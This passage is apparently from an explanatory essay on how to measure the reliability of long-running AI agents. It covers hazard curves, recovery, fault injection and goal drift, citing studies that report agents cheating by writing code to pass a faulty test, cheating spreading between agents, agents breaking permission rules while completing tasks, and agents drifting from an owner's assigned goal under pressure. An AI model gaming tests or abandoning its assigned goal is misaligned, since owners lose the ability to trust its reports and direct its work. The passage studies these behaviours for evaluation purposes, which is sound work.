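An agent whose hazard falls over time does better on long tasks than Ord's original model predicts, but worse on short ones. It succeeds about 14 times as often as predicted on tasks seven half-lives long, and fails about six times as often as predicted on tasks a hundredth of a half-life long.

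The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost identical between half a half-life and two half-lives. Success rates in that range are far from 0% and 100%, so even a modest number of tasks is enough to place the curve, and both formulas are flexible enough to fit. Toward the ends, the estimates depend more on the formula than on the data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. METR (2026) tested both curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and they predicted the results about equally well. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does, so forecasts can depend heavily on which curve is used.

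More tasks could settle the question, but the number needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. By a standard sample-size calculation, distinguishing the failure rates of 4.3% and 2.1% in the first row of the table takes about 400 independent tasks. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 20,000. Hamilton likewise estimates that separating the two curves at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and running each one eight times doesn't increase the number of independent tasks.

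The shape also affects how much a lower hazard lengthens time horizons. Ord notes that shapes have changed little as models improved, while the hazard has fallen at every task length. Halving the hazard at all times doubles every time horizon only if the hazard is constant, although the web version of Ord's essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) says this holds for any curve. With a shape of 0.6, halving the hazard multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and a cut of about a third is enough to double them.

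### How a pooled hazard can fall when no agent improves

Hamilton interpreted the falling hazard as a sign that models "get better over time" instead of accumulating errors. The data don't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard cases also produces a falling hazard.

Suppose a tester starts 100 shops. Half have honest suppliers, and the agent has a 1% chance of failing each day. The other half have dishonest suppliers, and the daily chance is 20%. Neither chance changes.

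| Day | Honest shops still running | Dishonest shops still running | Pooled hazard that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 45.7 | 6.7 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 41.3 | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 37.4 | 0.1 | 1.0% |

The pooled hazard falls by 90% even though no agent improves. The difficult shops fail early, so easy ones make up a growing share of the survivors. METR's tasks can produce the same effect. Some hour-long tasks are much harder for an agent than others, and as tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the kinds that suit it. Ord warned about this in a 2025 footnote.

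A hazard curve pooled across models can hide differences between them, as Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow game shows. Across all eight models, 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step and the hazard was low afterwards. But GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard throughout, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the game. Someone who relied on the pooled curve would think Llama and Devstral were fairly safe after the start and stop watching them too soon.

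Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, with some much harder than others. The Weibull shape fitted to the pooled curve was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for leading models. More generally, if tasks differ only by a constant multiplier on the hazard, and the mix of multipliers is the same at every task length, the pooled shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. A pooled shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

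Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they all face the same difficulty. Under Zhao's assumptions, the chance that two runs both complete a task of length *t* equals the chance that one run completes a task of length 2^(1/*k*) · *t*, where *k* is now the shape within tasks. If two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, the hazard is constant. If they both succeed as often as one attempt at a 1.4-hour task, *k* is 2 and the hazard rises.

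*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which Zhao cites, found that in METR's repeated runs, all attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. None of Zhao's main analyses of these runs found evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data, the analyses pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rise disappeared for all ten leading models.

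Even the results that suggest a rising hazard depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with 100 arithmetic problems, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each problem eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a second experiment, among runs with no earlier mistake, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A longer task can therefore be harder from early on, which could make the hazard seem to rise when someone compares tasks of different lengths.

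Zhao also compared the two halves of the 48-step runs, which avoids this problem. If the risk were no greater in the second half than in the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so the risk grew during the run for at least some problems. This is good evidence of a rising hazard in one small model on one kind of arithmetic that required no tools.

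### Why accuracy can fall within runs

Hamilton's falling hazards seem to conflict with studies in which agents get worse as they work. For example, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and took this as evidence of a rising hazard.

The hazard rate covers only the steps up to and including each run's first failure, whereas average accuracy per step also includes the steps after it. Mittal reports that the first error typically came about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recovered, so the last third of these runs includes many steps by agents that had already gone wrong.

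Suppose an agent's hazard of making its first error is a constant 5% per step, and it gets only 40% of steps right after that error. Its average accuracy still falls from 85% at step 5 to 56% at step 25, because failed runs stay in the average. In the same set of runs, a hazard pooled across cases can fall because difficult cases drop out. Neither trend shows whether a particular agent becomes more likely to fail as its job goes on.

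### What task results leave out

Ord, Hamilton and METR all fitted their curves to whether each completed attempt succeeded or failed. The curves show how often agents succeed on tasks that take people a certain time. The data don't include when an attempt went wrong, so they can't show whether an agent that failed an eight-hour task made the decisive mistake in its first minute or its last.

The time humans take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that tasks get steadily harder for these systems as human time increases, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes. Success rates therefore change little in that range, which makes the hazard per human minute look low. That low hazard may have nothing to do with how agents behave as they keep working.

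A shop owner therefore can't use a half-life of eight human hours to decide when to check on an agent. For that, the tester needs failure dates from long runs of the shop itself. Ideally, the tester would repeat each scenario several times and draw a separate curve for each, so that results from the easy shops don't obscure those from the hard ones.

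## Measuring recovery

The time to the first serious failure leaves out what happens afterwards. An agent that fails once a week and repairs itself within an hour is coherent 99.4% of the time. One that fails after a month and never recovers has a much better survival curve, but it is coherent for only about 8% of a year.

To capture the difference, a tester can record four measures.

| Measure | Definition |
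|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Share of serious failures after which the agent returns to coherent work within a set time, such as 14 days |
| Time to detection | Time from the onset until the agent's messages or actions show that it has noticed the problem |
| Time to recovery | Time from the onset until the agent is working coherently again |
| Damage left behind | Lost money, missed sales and broken promises that remain after the recovery |

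The codebook needs a rule for when coherent work has resumed. One option is the first day of the first seven-day stretch in which the agent does its duties and no longer acts on the error. Suppose the shop log above continues, and on day 62 the agent realizes that it placed both coffee orders itself. It refills the shelf on day 63 and works normally from then on. The failure began on day 33, so the time to detection is 29 days and the time to recovery is 30. The damage includes the sales lost while the shelf was empty. The agent also stopped working on day 42, before it had recovered from the duplicate order, so the tester should count one failure instead of two.

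Some runs end before the agent recovers. Their recovery times are censored, so the Kaplan-Meier method works here too, with recovery as the event.

Damage needs to be measured separately from recovery time because a quick recovery can still be expensive. If the agent that fails weekly places a duplicate $480 coffee order each time and notices an hour later, too late to cancel, the duplicates cost about $25,000 a year.

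### The two-state model

The simplest model treats the agent as either coherent or incoherent at any moment. If *U* is the average length of a coherent period and *D* is the average time to recovery, the long-run share of time the agent is coherent is

*A* = *U* / (*U* + *D*)

Engineers call this availability. With 20 days between a recovery and the next failure, and two days to recover, it is 20/22, or 91%.

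Now suppose the agent never recovers by itself, but a person checks it once a week and repairs any failure immediately. A failure waits about 3.5 days for the next check, so availability is roughly 20/23.5, or 85%. If the hazard is constant and the checks are *c* days apart, the exact formula is

*A* = (*U*/*c*) · (1 − e^(−*c*/*U*))

This gives 97.5% for daily checks, 84.4% for weekly checks and 52% for checks every 30 days. To match the agent that recovers in two days, the person would have to check about every four days.

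Availability doesn't show how long each failure lasts. An agent that alternates between 20 good days and 2 bad ones scores 91%, and so does one that alternates between 200 and 20, but a shop that survives 2 days of neglect may not survive 20. The formula also applies only if the agent recovers from every failure. If one in ten of the first agent's failures is permanent, it lasts an average of 218 days, or ten coherent periods and nine recoveries, before it fails permanently.

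### When a mistake becomes permanent

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how a scaffold can make recovery impossible. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the winning strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The most reliable simple method was usually to make each move in a separate model call that showed only the current position. This prevents old text from confusing the model, but it also removes the history the model would need to notice an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

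Errors were concentrated on a few hard moves, where OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on larger puzzles. Taking a majority vote among several answers doesn't help on these moves. If a model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time, a majority of three votes is wrong 65% of the time, and more votes raise the error rate further.

Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, so that it can spot a bad move by its consequences. With *n* = 13, o4-mini then solved 76% of puzzles, compared with none when it voted on single moves. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), looking ahead likewise let agents succeed after early errors from which step-by-step methods rarely recovered. But Pushkin and Abbé's method catches errors before they take effect and never takes back a move once the software has accepted it. This is easier than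 fixing the problems in a shop that an agent has run on a false assumption for a week.

Better error correction may also be one reason agents can now complete longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR examined 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by the newer o1. Repeating failed actions explained 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's, and METR concluded that newer models adapt to mistakes much better. However, failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16. The comparison is also uneven because o1 failed on harder tasks. METR's time horizon can't be used to isolate the contribution of error correction because it includes the agent's own recoveries, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out. An agent can reach a longer horizon by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them.

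### A recovery after 836 messages

Backlund and Petersson found that agents in the original Vending-Bench rarely recovered once they had gone off course, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245, it wrote that its vending business had failed and that it could not continue. The software kept replying with the same reminder that the agent should use its tools. By message 970, the agent was writing pleas for something to do and offers to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a vending machine.

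It then began to narrate its situation as a story in which the agent listlessly checked its inbox. At message 1,081, it noticed the date on an email it had seen before. The email had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods had probably come after that attempt too. It told its helper to restock and made some sales.

The time from giving up to detection was 836 messages. That may have been short in simulated days, but a real shop would have continued to owe bills during that time. The agent mostly repaired itself, since the reminders contained no new information and the decisive email was already in the inbox. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same reminders in its shortest run and never resumed work.

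### Inserting faults on purpose

Natural failures are rare and hard to date. A tester can get more data by inserting faults at known times.

| Fault | How to insert it in the shop | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Add a line to the agent's notes that a supplier has cancelled an order | Check with the supplier before reordering |
| Lost order | Let the supplier accept an order but block the confirmation | Find out whether the order exists before sending another |
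| Failed tool | Make the pricing tool return errors for two days | Try again later, or tell the owner |

Inserting a fault does not always make an agent lose coherence, so the tester should report separately how many agents avoided the fault, how many fell for it and recovered, and how many fell for it and never recovered. The tester should also repeat each run without the fault to check whether the agent can do the job at all.

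Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, used such pairs to test the lost order. In their main study, an action such as a payment went through but the agent received an error. If *C*ᵢ is 1 when the agent succeeds without the fault in pair *i*, and *F*ᵢ is 1 when it succeeds with the fault, the conditional recovery rate is

Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ

Across 2,880 pairs of runs with and without the fault, agents succeeded 83.5% of the time without it. In the pairs where they did, they also succeeded with the fault 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3% of runs duplicated the action. The main study used two small Llama models, but commercial models also showed a gap between competence and recovery. Much of the gap comes from the surrounding software. When the server recognized repeated requests by a unique key, agents recovered in every pair where they had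 succeeded without the fault, and they duplicated no actions in those pairs.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) reports 1,350 tests with permanent, temporary and intermittent tool faults. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. Most of the faults were permanent, so some of the lost points may have been impossible to recover. To measure how long agents take to recover, testers need faults that the agents can work around.

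If a fault ends on its own, sales may recover even though the agent did nothing useful. The simulator in MerchantBench raises suppliers' prices, withdraws products and delays shipments, then returns each to normal after a random time hidden from the agent. Shi and colleagues built it this way to stop the shop's conditions from drifting. Running a fixed-rule program through the same faults would show how much of the recovery happens without any good decision by the agent.

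*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports the most persistent false belief. Inhabitants of a simulated settlement were told about a batch of goods that did not exist. Those who trusted the source made 837 to 961 futile attempts per run to use the batch and remained wrong all week, while those who distrusted it made none. However, the inhabitants followed fixed rules that gave them no way to learn from a refusal. In a separate test involving a reserved resource, inhabitants controlled by a language model tried to use it one to three times per run, compared with about 40 times for the rule-based version. The experiment is a good template for a test, but it is weak evidence that language models hold on to false beliefs.

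Testers should include faults that produce no error message. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a survival game, found that most eventually overcame explicit errors but struggled when nothing prompted them to act. Testers should also count false repairs, such as cancelling a valid order. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, asking models to correct themselves without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve their reasoning and can make it worse.

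### Resuming from an agent's own errors

Inserted faults may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by restoring computers to their state 0 to 25 steps after such a mistake and letting the agent continue. They created 2,250 of these starting points from the failed runs of six models.

Without hints, the models noticed that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of cases. In the cases where they resumed right after the error and noticed it, they took an average of 9 to 42 steps to notice it, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 went on to complete 23.7% of its tasks, GPT 5.5 completed 21.7% and Kimi-K3 completed 12.0%. The other three each completed less than 5%.

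These figures are lower than the recovery rate for mistakes in general because Hu and colleagues used only errors that an agent had failed to undo the first time. GPT 5.5 succeeded on 85% of tasks from a clean start, so its few failures were probably especially difficult.

Hu and colleagues repeated each test with two kinds of hint to find out where recovery fails. The table combines results from the three strongest models.

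| Information given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| An error has occurred | 24.3% |
| The step, application and type of the error | 36.8% |

Finding the error was a bigger obstacle than knowing that one existed, but agents failed to complete most tasks even with exact directions. When the error was in an application no longer on screen, unaided agents returned to it in 33% of runs. With directions, agents returned in 93% of runs, but only about one in ten of those that returned completed the task.

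No model recovered after 25 steps, when the screenshot of the error had dropped out of the 20-image context window. Hu and colleagues see the lost image as a key cause. This is plausible, but the published rates imply that Opus 4.8 had only seven starting points at that depth. If its true recovery rate had stayed at the 18% measured after 20 steps, it would have had about a one in four chance of recovering from none of them.

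Recovery can improve with training. Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, which raised its recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.33%. A similar amount of training on error-free work left the rate unchanged. But even the model trained on repairs never recovered from an error after 20 steps or more.

### Self-repair and outside repair

The tester should record what started each recovery. A recovery is a self-repair if the agent finds and fixes the problem using information it could already reach. It is an outside repair if a person sends a correction, the scaffold restarts the agent, or someone restores a checkpoint (an earlier saved state). Automatic retries are easy to overlook, but they also count as outside repairs. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that a plugin for Google's agent software retries a failed tool up to three times. An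 agent that recovers only with outside help may do much worse in another scaffold.

A repair also has to remove the cause of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. When agents responded to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. None of the responses fully removed the error, which is unsurprising because the sample included only failed runs. The finding therefore describes how repairs fail but can't be used to estimate a recovery rate.

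The Claude model that annotated the 95 runs judged that restoring a checkpoint would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

### What durable execution restores

Durable execution protects a long job from crashes. As Prakash explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the software saves the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds the program's state from the saved results. If the shop agent's server restarts while the agent is waiting three weeks for coffee, the agent can keep waiting without reordering.

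The method has a gap when a crash comes after the supplier accepts an order but before the software saves the result. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by interrupting actions that models had proposed earlier. Simple setups repeated the action in 117 of 200 crash and replay tests. There were no repeats with a full system that logged each action, gave it a unique key and, after a crash, queried the target system to check whether the action had gone through. Without that query, the system still made no duplicates, but it couldn't determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 tests where the crash followed the action. The full system handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest setup, which matters little to a shop that places a few orders a week.

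Unique keys are also less dependable with agents than with ordinary programs. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request each time it retries. If the software derives the key from the wording, an order for "60 bags" and one for "five cases of 12" get different keys, and the supplier ships both. The key should therefore identify the purchase the agent is trying to make.

Keeping the official record outside the agent helps too. Marsden and colleagues stopped their language model partway through its work and restarted it with no memory except what the settlement's records supplied. It didn't repeat any work in any of the three runs.

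Durable execution restores saved information without checking whether it is true or still current. A supplier may have raised its price during the outage, and any false belief in the saved history is restored too. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's memory file contained the false claim that the agent couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. The agent's towers became taller only after the researchers erased every mention of that belief.

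## Measuring drift from the assigned goal

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible. This makes it harder to detect than a breakdown. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to buy fair-trade coffee whenever it can, although ordinary coffee earns more. During a shortage the agent buys some ordinary coffee, sees that it sells well and buys more the next week. Three months later, most of the coffee on the shelf is ordinary. Checking each order for errors or looking at the bank balance would not reveal the drift, because every order was correct and the balance is higher than ever.

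A test that checks only the final result can miss this. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had 14 models help simulated patients get care, for example by getting a walker paid for and delivered. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a required permission. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but followed all the rules in only 52.5%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successes on customer-service tasks. Success rates leave out these violations, but the violations alone don't show drift, because an agent can break a rule in its first minute.

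### A drift score and a drift rate

A drift score is the distance between what the agent does and what an agent serving the assigned goal would do in the same situation. For the coffee shop, the tester could use the share of the weekly coffee budget that goes to fair-trade coffee. Let *a*ₜ be the agent's share in week *t*, and *r*ₜ the share chosen by a reference agent with the same instructions and the same shop but no history. The drift score is

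*D*ₜ = *r*ₜ − *a*ₜ

and the drift rate between weeks *s* and *t* is (*D*ₜ − *D*ₛ) / (*t* − *s*).

| Week | Agent's fair-trade share | Reference share | Drift score | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0 | $300 |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | $320 |
| 8 | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | $390 |
| 12 | 45% | 95% | 0.50 | $430 |

The drift rate averaged 0.045 per week over the whole period, but it rose from 0.017 in the first three weeks to 0.075 in the last four. Profit also rose throughout. By week 8 the agent's share had fallen by 35 points since week 1, but only 20 of them count as drift, because the fair-trade supplier was short of stock that week and the reference agent bought less too.

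The quality of the score depends on the reference. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 as the reference and measures how far the tested model's probabilities for each next token differ from GPT-4.1's. In a rewriting task of eight turns, the score averaged about 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in wording between the two models, so a tester using this method should look at how the score changes from the first turn.

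Dongre and colleagues found that the scores levelled off instead of growing. They also plotted each change in the score, which they call drift velocity, against the current score, and took a downward slope as evidence of a force that pulls the model back towards the goal. This is weak evidence, because an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one by chance, so noisy scores would produce a downward slope even if drift were rising steadily. Conversations this short also can't show whether drift levels off over weeks.

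A single score can also mix different faults. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates abandoning a plan from carrying out the planned action on the wrong object, such as sending the right order to the wrong supplier. The software works out a reference plan at every step and hides it from the agent. When Arjmandi removed the component that stores the agent's plan, abandonment rose from 0 to 1 while wrong-object errors stayed at 0. This result is unsurprising, since an agent can hardly follow a plan it never sees, and none of the agents completed a level of the test games. The distinction is still useful because the two faults need different repairs.

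### Two goals in a trading simulation

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed early study of goal drift. In it, an agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions give it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter it receives a budget and a list of stocks. The profitable stocks all have high emissions, so the agent can't serve both goals at once.

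In one experiment, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns, but no message told it to change its goal. In another, the instructions gave the agent a temporary goal of maximising profits until the fund reached $5 billion, after which it had to switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks.

Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of drift by comparing test runs with a baseline run that had neither pressure nor a temporary goal. Drift by action is the fall from the baseline in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its goal. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift by inaction, which applies after a temporary goal, is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal, minus the same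 share in the baseline.

Agents given a plain statement of the goal drifted substantially under pressure alone. Scores for drift by action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly for every model. But the baseline runs all used the forceful prompt, so some of the drift measured with the plain prompt may come from the difference in wording.

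The temporary goal caused more drift, even with the forceful prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing it for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, with only slight drift by inaction in the hardest setting. Agents were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones, so a tester who looked only at new purchases would have underestimated the drift.

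The scores need careful interpretation for two reasons. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging, so random variation alone produces some apparent drift. If test runs fall 0.1 above the baseline half the time and 0.1 below it the other half, the average score is 0.05 instead of 0. The action score also covers the whole test period, so an agent that invests wrongly for five quarters and perfectly for the next five still ends with a score of about 0.5.

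To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the history of the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so the distance between the instructions and the current text can't explain most of the drift. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant. A high drift score in the random-string test may also indicate a breakdown rather than a change of aim, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, and unspent money counts as drift.

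### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It scored each quarter's portfolio separately, so an agent that recovered could return to a drift score of zero. All the newer models stayed at or near zero through 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for low emissions, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

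The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason at length before acting, usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The others typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

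All of the handovers under pressure started from one GPT-4o mini run, so the ranking of models could change with a different history. The result still matters for long jobs, because a model that shows no drift when it starts from a clean history may drift when it continues from one that already contains drift. This could happen when an owner switches to a cheaper model halfway through or lets one agent continue another's work.

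A short test of the instruction hierarchy, the principle that a model should put its developer's standing instructions above a later message from a user, was a poor predictor of which models resist drift. Menon and colleagues told the agent to maximise profits and then had a user tell it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the original goal in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to do so, although it had been among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings.

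Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so treating the sickest patients first counted as drift. Most models recovered well in this setting when given a history that contained drift. A drift score measures how closely an agent follows its assigned goal, regardless of whether that goal is good.

### Rules that disappear from the summary

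Compaction can cause something that looks like drift. In the tests in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), an agent receives a rule early on, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does a long stretch of ordinary work, the scaffold compacts the history, and someone asks for an action that the rule forbids.

None of the seven models broke a rule when they could see the full history. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of tests. Agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they did so in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it. Models that had never received the rules took the forbidden actions 47% of the time. An agent whose summary omits a rule therefore behaves much like one that never received it, and can break the rule without any change in its aims.

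The rules most at risk are those that only the owner can supply. Violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing personal data. The shop's $15 price limit is an arbitrary policy. Violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds, and an agent that works for weeks may go through many more.

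The model that writes the summary also matters more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of tests with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 tests. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones kept more of the rules. When the scaffold reinserted the exact rule after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero for all seven models.

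If compaction removes a rule from the context window, the drift score should jump soon afterwards, whereas copying past behaviour should raise it gradually. To tell the two apart, the tester should record whether each rule was in the context window at each action.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told to report a task they couldn't complete and not to cheat by writing code just to satisfy a test, which is called reward hacking.

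In the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the software had labelled "accepted". An AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat gave only partial protection, since 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

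Cheating could carry over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that most of the effect came from having the full conversation.

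Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem there, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This may be partly because no submission in the networks carried an "accepted" label. The study shows that cheating can persist into the next task, but not whether it lasts for days. It also gives another reason to distrust success rates, because every successful cheat raises the number of tests passed.

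### Drift or adaptation

The hardest part of measuring drift is distinguishing it from a sensible response to new facts, such as buying ordinary coffee because the fair-trade supplier has closed. In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues separately assess how consistently an agent follows its goal and how well it responds to evidence.

A workable rule is that an agent may change its methods in response to evidence, but only its owner may change its goal. Arike and colleagues therefore wrote messages that argued for profit on grounds unrelated to the environment, such as the needs of pensioners. An agent that gave in to these messages was serving a different goal. If an email had instead argued that a richer fund could do more for the climate later, an agent that pursued profit might still have been trying to reduce emissions.

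*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that put one value above another, such as speed above security. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security, it rarely drifted, which suggests that models give way more easily when the pressure agrees with values they already hold.

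But some of the comments looked like official notices. One reported that auditors had found a critical privacy problem and banned the practice the instructions required, "effective immediately". A human programmer who saw such a notice would probably stop and ask. Counting every departure from the original rule as drift penalises an agent for taking the notice seriously. The codebook should list checking with the owner as the better response. Saebo and colleagues left outright refusals out of their scores for a related reason, since a refusal doesn't show which way the agent would have acted.

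*BeliefShift* (2026), which tests how well models keep track of a user's changing opinions, penalises changes made without evidence and rewards those made with it. GPT-4o registered real changes well but also drifted without evidence, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift but missed real changes. An agent can therefore get an excellent drift score by rarely changing at all. A tester should include events that ought to change the agent's behaviour and report how often the agent responds to them.

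Under the codebook, new information already counts as a reason for changing a plan. To measure drift, a coder should also check whether the information was true and whether it concerned the means or the goal. It also helps to check what the agent does once the information no longer applies. In the coffee example, the shortage ended after week 8 and the reference agent went back to 95% fair-trade coffee. The agent being measured bought even less fair-trade coffee, which is a strong sign of drift.

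Automatic monitors can help find cases for coders to read. With its two larger models, the monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) wrongly flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs. But if only 5 runs in 100 drift and the monitor catches all of them, it could also flag about four harmless runs, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

### Controls

The comparison with a fresh agent, suggested earlier for revenue, can also measure drift, but the fresh agent's briefing must leave out the old agent's notes because they may contain the drifted goal. The tester should also score new decisions separately from inherited stock, because even an agent that follows the assigned goal needs time to sell 200 bags of ordinary coffee.

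A second control is to restate the goal to a copy of the original agent. In Dongre and colleagues' tests, reminders lowered the drift score, though for some models it rose again later. Another copy should receive a neutral message of similar length, in case any interruption lowers the score.

| Fresh agent | Original agent after a reminder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from the goal too | Either result | New evidence, unclear instructions or the model's own leanings |
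| Serves the goal | Returns to it and stays | The goal had dropped out of the context window or had too little influence |
| Serves the goal | Returns briefly or not at all | The agent's history keeps pulling it away |

The result in the first row doesn't rule out drift. GPT-5 mini's preference for security came from its training, so a fresh copy that read the same comments might drift in the same direction. Running the whole job again without the pressure, as Arike and colleagues and Saebo and colleagues did, shows whether the pressure caused the drift. In Saebo and colleagues' runs without hostile comments, some agents still broke the rule more often as the runs went on. A model judge that checked for deliberate violations didn't confirm that these were deliberate, so the agents may just have failed to follow the instruction.

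## Finding out what causes the decay

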